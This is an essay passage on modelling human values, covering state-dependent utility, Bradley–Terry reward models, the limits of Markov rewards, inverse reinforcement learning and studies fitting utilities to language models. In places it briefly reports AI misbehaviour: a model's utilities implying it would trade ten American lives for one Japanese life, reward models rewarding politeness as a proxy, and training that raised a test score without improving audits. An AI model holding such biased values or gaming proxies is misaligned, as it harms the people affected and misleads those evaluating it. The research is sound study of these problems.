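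The utility that explains a person's choice can also differ from how well their life goes. Suppose Joan refuses the bet because she expects to feel guilt worth $3, but would actually feel only 50 cents' worth. A function fitted to her choices gives the bet a value of −$1, but her actual feelings would have made it worth $1.50. An adviser who wanted her to be happier should tell her that the guilt will be mild. The World Cup researchers concluded that fans do overestimate how bad it would feel to bet against their own team. But the adviser's news would not matter to Joan if she refused out of commitment, in Sen's sense, because her feelings would not have been her reason for refusing.

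### When prediction is enough

An economist who only wants to predict bets does not need to separate belief from value and can work with their product instead. Baccelli describes this response to state-dependent utility but rejects it for his own purposes. For the betting fan, a dollar has a weight of 0.6 after a win and 0.4 after a defeat. These weights predict her bets whether she believes her team's chance of winning is 60%, 75% or 43%.

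The weights no longer make the two models' predictions match when something changes her belief but not the value of money to her. Suppose a forecaster whom she trusts completely puts her team's chance at 60%. If she already believed this, her odds stay at 1.5 to 1. If she believed 75% and values a dollar half as much after a win, her odds fall to (0.6 × 0.5)/0.4, or 0.75 to 1. The two models made the same prediction for every bet before the forecast, but the first now predicts that she will risk twice as much as the second predicts.

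Similar errors can matter for policy. Tsakas describes research that combines women's estimates of their chance of becoming pregnant with their choices of birth control. Researchers use these to infer how much the women want or don't want to become pregnant, and to predict how they would respond to new policies. Because the women care whether they become pregnant, it is difficult to measure their beliefs without error, and any error carries over into the predictions.

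The same applies to reasons for refusing. A bookmaker who knows only that people like Joan refuse to bet against their team can predict that they will refuse again tomorrow. To change their minds, he would need to know why they refuse. Publishing the odds would persuade only those with mistaken beliefs, and offering anonymous accounts would persuade only those who fear their friends' opinion. A model that only predicts is therefore easiest to defend when the new choices closely resemble the old ones. If two models predict differently for choices that people will actually face, looking for the real reason is part of predicting well.

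Some decisions require knowing a person's beliefs or values separately, even if no further bet would distinguish the models. Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. In Baccelli's example, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his opinion before she agrees to the operation. Suppose he thinks her chance of survival is one in two, but would enjoy money half as much without her. An observer who overlooked this effect on his enjoyment could predict every bet he would make and still wrongly tell her that he puts her chance at two in three.

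## Modelling human preferences in AI systems

Developers who train AI assistants usually use people's choices between pairs of answers to estimate what those people want. This estimate then shapes how the assistant handles requests that nobody has judged, so it has to generalize beyond those choices.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and gives the answer a single number. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

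The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.05 if that probability was 95% and 3.0 if it was 5%, so training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

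As with utilities, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. But differences between scores reflect how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how they trade outcomes against risk. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap in scores is ln(99/1), or 4.6. If 60% prefer advice to stand by a friend, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.4, even if they care far more about friendship than about spelling.

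The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate the formula's assumptions, which include transitive preferences, a single score for each answer and no differences between the people judging. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the formula does not imply that human values are single numbers, and recommends testing a reward model on new comparisons instead of reading its scores as absolute utilities.

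### What a single score keeps and drops

Suppose a woman runs a café with an old friend who has fallen ill. The café is losing money, a competitor has offered her a job, and she asks an AI assistant what to do. Answer A advises her to take the job, and answer B advises her to stay until her friend is well. Of 100 people who compare the answers, 60 choose B.

The scores record that people tend to prefer B, and by how much, but not why. Perhaps 25 people chose B out of loyalty, 20 because they expected the café to recover, and 15 because B was more warmly written. If another woman asks the same question about a café that is certain to close, the 20 who were counting on a recovery switch to A, and B loses 40 to 60. If all 60 had chosen B out of loyalty, B would still win. The gap in scores for the original question is 0.4 in both cases.

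A reward model takes the whole request as input, so it can score the two cafés differently if its training data include enough similar cases. Otherwise it relies on whatever the preferred answers had in common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if many preferred answers were polite, the model may reward politeness even where it is irrelevant. An assistant trained with that model could then learn to give warm advice to people who wanted loyal advice.

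Facts missing from the request can also distort the scores. Suppose people ask whether to leave but describe the other person only as "my business partner". In 60% of cases the partner is only a colleague, and leaving is better by 1 unit of utility. In the other 40% he is an old friend, and leaving is worse by 10. Advice to stay has the higher expected utility, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 1. But if each person judges the advice by their own situation, advice to leave wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on information missing from the reward model's input, its scores rank answers by how often they win, not by expected utility.

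### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Systems that act over many steps, such as robots, usually receive a reward at each step and learn to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, in his "reward hypothesis", that we can think of every goal in this way. The usual kind of reward is a Markov reward, which depends only on the system's current state and what it does there, not on how it reached that state.

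In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward function. One is to move around a grid in any direction, as long as it is always the same direction. Loyalty to a team can have the same structure, as when a supporter may back either the Reds or the Blues but must back the same team in both matches of a season.

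| | Reward in the first match | Reward in the second match |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the Reds | a | c |
| Backs the Blues | b | d |

Loyal supporters get a + c or b + d, and disloyal ones get a + d or b + c. Each pair of totals adds up to a + b + c + d, so the loyal totals cannot both be higher than the disloyal ones, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

Such cases also arise outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small simulated environments and almost always found some with no suitable reward. The proportion of sets without one grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike.

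Another of their counterexamples involves situations that never arise. A designer may want an agent that would help a friend in an emergency, even if there is never an emergency. In that case, an agent that would help behaves the same as one that wouldn't, and both earn the same reward. Yet people often care whether their friends would help them in an emergency.

These results assume a finite environment, agents that follow fixed rules, and a reward that does not depend on the past. Within those limits, Abel and colleagues provide efficient procedures that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so the designer needs to know where the agent will be used.

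### The axioms behind reward maximization

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They start with preferences over histories, which record everything an agent observes and does, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the designer can reward each new event by the utility it adds, though that reward may depend on everything that came before.

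A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. In terms of utilities, it means that for any event t followed by a history h,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If we compare two ways the history could continue after t, the term r(t) cancels out. The event can shrink the difference between them or leave it unchanged, but it can't enlarge or reverse it.

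Promises enlarge the difference in value between keeping them and breaking them. Suppose visiting a friend on Saturday is worth 1 unit more to a man than staying at home, but 10 units more if he has promised to go. His preferences violate the fifth axiom. Allowing a discount factor of 10 would not help, because the promise would then multiply every later difference in value by 10, including the difference between tea and coffee.

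*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces their goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Bowling and colleagues' theorem concerns goals that someone can state rationally, whether or not people pursue them rationally. They do not claim that people's behaviour obeys the axioms.

### Adding the promise to the state

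A designer can get around the problem by using redescription again to include the promise in the state, the machine's record of its situation. "Saturday, having promised to visit" and "Saturday, with no promise" are then different states, and staying at home can carry a large penalty only in the first.

The designer must decide in advance which parts of the past matter, and each addition makes learning harder. One yes-or-no record doubles the number of states, and 20 of them multiply it by about a million. Keeping the whole history avoids this choice, but if ten things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues point out that such rewards generally require complete memory.

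The designer must also reward the right thing. If an agent gains 5 units for every promise it keeps, it can do well by making and keeping dozens of trivial promises. If it only loses units for breaking promises, it may make none. A person who values keeping her word usually wants to do neither.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a compromise called a reward machine. It tracks only which stage a task has reached, such as "no promise", "promised" or "kept", so the record stays small. Someone still has to choose the stages or find a way to learn them from behaviour.

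### Rewards that read the whole text

Language models make it easier to include history, because the state can be the whole conversation. A reward model that takes all of it as input can detect whether the assistant kept a promise to check a figure. A defender of reward models can argue that a reward over detailed text can therefore track any value people can describe, including loyalty to a particular friend for particular reasons.

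Bowling and colleagues' result for whole histories supports this argument if the person's preferences satisfy the first four axioms. The result does not cover someone who refuses to rank loyalty against money, or who gives loyalty absolute priority. I think the argument still answers the objection that rewards cannot represent promises.

But it shows only that a suitable reward exists, not that anyone can find it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that making utility functions more expressive also makes them harder to identify, because a function that values only the exact sequence of things a shopper has bought will fit her purchases perfectly. The reward model for the café question had a similar problem, because its data did not show how much of people's support for B came from loyalty.

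### Values and mistakes in the same behaviour

Some systems estimate values from what people do instead of asking them to compare answers. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. The method has to allow for human error, which creates another problem besides the difficulty of separating beliefs from values.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The planner, which includes the person's biases, turns their values into actions. If a woman visits her friend every Saturday, at least three such combinations fit her behaviour.

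| Her values | Her planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting is good | Chooses the best option | Visits |
| Visiting is bad | Chooses the worst option | Visits |
| Nothing matters | Visits regardless of her values | Visits |

More observation does not help, because the three combinations would fit equally well even if we knew what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well, fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination. A combination whose planner just lists her actions and ignores her values is about as simple as any that fits. A realistic account needs a longer program, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing both her values and her planner adds almost nothing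 to the length, so the opposite account of what she wants is about as simple as the realistic one.

Misreading a person's preferences could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does, the person's behaviour fits some reward function by which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

The argument about simplicity in Armstrong and Mindermann's "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The argument also doesn't rule out that people can infer each other's values, as they do every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about values or rationality that do not come from observation alone. For example, we normally assume that a woman who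 visits her friend every week is not trying to do what she hates.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A system would then treat a hurried choice as weaker evidence of someone's values than a choice made after long thought. This seems right for choosing a mortgage, but it could lead to wrong conclusions about loyalty. Asked to sell a friend's secret, many people refuse without thinking about it at all. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, readers doubted a hospital director's commitment when the director deliberated for a long time over a child's life. A system that gave more weight to slow choices would therefore give less weight to some of people's firmest values.

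### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to what they call the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as the basic facts about what people value. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or health, which both describe and evaluate an act. A record that someone prefers B to A leaves out these reasons and concepts, so a system that learns only the preference will struggle to extend it to new cases in ways the person would endorse.

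They propose modelling decisions in three stages. For the café owner, separate procedures would first evaluate how loyal each option is, how much it pays and how it would affect her health. Another would then use these evaluations to rank the options where possible, leaving some unranked. A final procedure would choose an action. They also argue that developers should align an assistant with standards for what a good assistant does, agreed by the people it affects, instead of with its user's preferences. They present the paper as a research agenda and do not test whether a system built this way would predict people's choices better.

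De Font-Reaulx (2025) makes a narrower criticism in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, arguing that a utility function cannot represent that someone values one thing because of another. For example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she does not want flu. A system observing her choice might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and would then fail to predict that she also washes her hands. De Font-Reaulx would instead calculate the value of being vaccinated as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things she cares about. If flu is worth −50 to her and the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth (0.1 × −50) − (0.3 × −50) = 10.

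Linking values in this way helps with cases nobody has observed. De Font-Reaulx has never seen how Emmanuel Macron's cousin behaves around scorpions, but is confident that the cousin would not want one in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin presumably values.

This is a fair criticism of systems that attach a reward directly to being vaccinated. It is less damaging to expected-utility theory, which can already derive the value of a means from the value of its end, as in the penicillin example. The proposed calculation also fails to capture the "because" in loyalty. A man who visits someone because they are friends does not think that the visit *causes* the friendship. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the visit would just have a high value in itself, and his reason for making it would again be missing.

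How much these omissions matter depends partly on how common they are. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. Of the same papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximization, and only 9% based values on principles.

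The sample partly explains these figures. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited at least one of four influential works, most of them on training from human feedback, and they acknowledge that utility maximization is built into that method. Their readers also disagreed quite often. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70%, and the rate was only 53% for whether a paper had a "thin" or "thick" idea of values. A paper that uses preferences does not necessarily leave out loyalty, since preferences in Hausman's sense include commitments. But such papers usually lose the information about which commitments were involved.

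### The preferences of language models

Researchers have also used utility functions to study the preferences of language models themselves, rather than human values. This work is relevant here because some developers now use language models in place of human judges. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome with a formula much like Bradley–Terry.

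The larger models had more consistent preferences, and their utilities for lotteries came closer to the expected utility of the prizes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of options formed a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. The utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

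Later tests suggest that Mazeika and colleagues went too far in concluding that value systems emerge as models grow. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcome descriptions and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same outcome. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version series passed this test, although the models ordered the versions correctly about 97% of the time when comparing them directly with each other.

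Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where about 40% of the series passed, and best on questions about life and species. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the pass rate of GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, from 25% to 58%. Model size made no clear difference. Most series rose overall, but the test is strict because one small dip fails a whole series of seven. It can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it chooses every version equally often. This may have helped Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, 80%, although its choices changed little from one version to the next.

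Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's utilities predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. The utilities they fitted for seven models correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know the outcome favoured the entries written for outcomes the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

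The models could have written better, since judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The sponsor also affected their writing, as their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons when success would fund something harmful. Their fitted utilities therefore represent their rankings well, but are not evidence that the models work to bring about what they rank highly.

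Evidence on loyalty is thin. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people's moral judgments change a great deal when a case involves someone close, such as when a person breaks the law for a parent instead of a stranger. Many language models' judgments changed less, or inconsistently. A developer who used such models as judges could end up training an assistant to treat parents and strangers more alike than people do.

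*Loyal Agents* (2026) uses "loyal" in a different sense, to describe an AI agent that protects its user's interests when negotiating or when someone tries to manipulate it. Prompting models to reason about loyalty improved some models' performance and worsened others'. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on one kind of task fell from 0.54 to 0.45. An agent could do well on this test without understanding why its user refuses to bet against their football team.

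To test how a reward model handles sacred values, researchers could adapt the peace-deal experiment by Ginges and colleagues. They could have the model score a proposal to give up land, then the same proposal with a large payment added. If the score rises for readers who would find the payment insulting, the model has learned that money is usually welcome but hasn't learned when it is an insult.

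### Written principles, stated reasons and separate scores

A developer can write values down instead of inferring them from choices alone. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AIs behaving well, reduced misbehaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases like those in the test improved its score there but not in separate audits. This is some evidence that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than training it on examples of approved choices.

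But the experiments measured misbehaviour, and a model can behave well without weighing loyalty as its user would. A written principle such as "respect people's commitments" does not determine whether the café owner has made a commitment. Developers can also have a model compare answers against written principles and then train a reward model on the results, but the reward model again reduces each answer to a single score.

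Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an assistant should respond to divisive requests, including one about abortion. The chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in such a situation, and other participants judged which of the resulting values were wiser in that context. About 89% felt the process represented them well. In the café question, asking for reasons could separate people who were thinking of the friendship from people who expected the café to recover. But people may give flattering reasons, as Joan might when explaining why she refused to bet against her team. A process that feels fair also does not necessarily produce an assistant that gives good advice.

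A developer can also keep separate scores, for example one for loyalty and one for income. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did something similar by applying a model of polite speech, in which a speaker weighs competing aims, to language models. They found that the weights shifted most early in training, and that the choice of base model and its original training text had more lasting effects than the feedback data or the training method. This approach can show trade-offs that a single score would hide, but the researchers have to choose the aims in advance.

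An agent that scores its goals separately still needs a rule for combining the scores, and some plausible rules break the expected-utility axioms. Suppose an agent must earn as much as possible while keeping the chance of betraying a confidence to 1% or less. Plan A earns nothing and carries no risk, and plan B earns 10 with a 2% risk, so the agent must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent carries out its chosen plan or does nothing. Plan B then earns 5 on average with a 1% risk, which the rule allows, so the agent chooses B. Adding the same coin toss to both plans reverses its choice, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits do not always fit a reward function.

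An assistant that only gives advice may not need a rule for combining the scores. It could tell the café owner that staying is better for the friendship and leaving is better for her income, and let her decide. An agent that has to answer the job offer on her behalf cannot leave the choice open.
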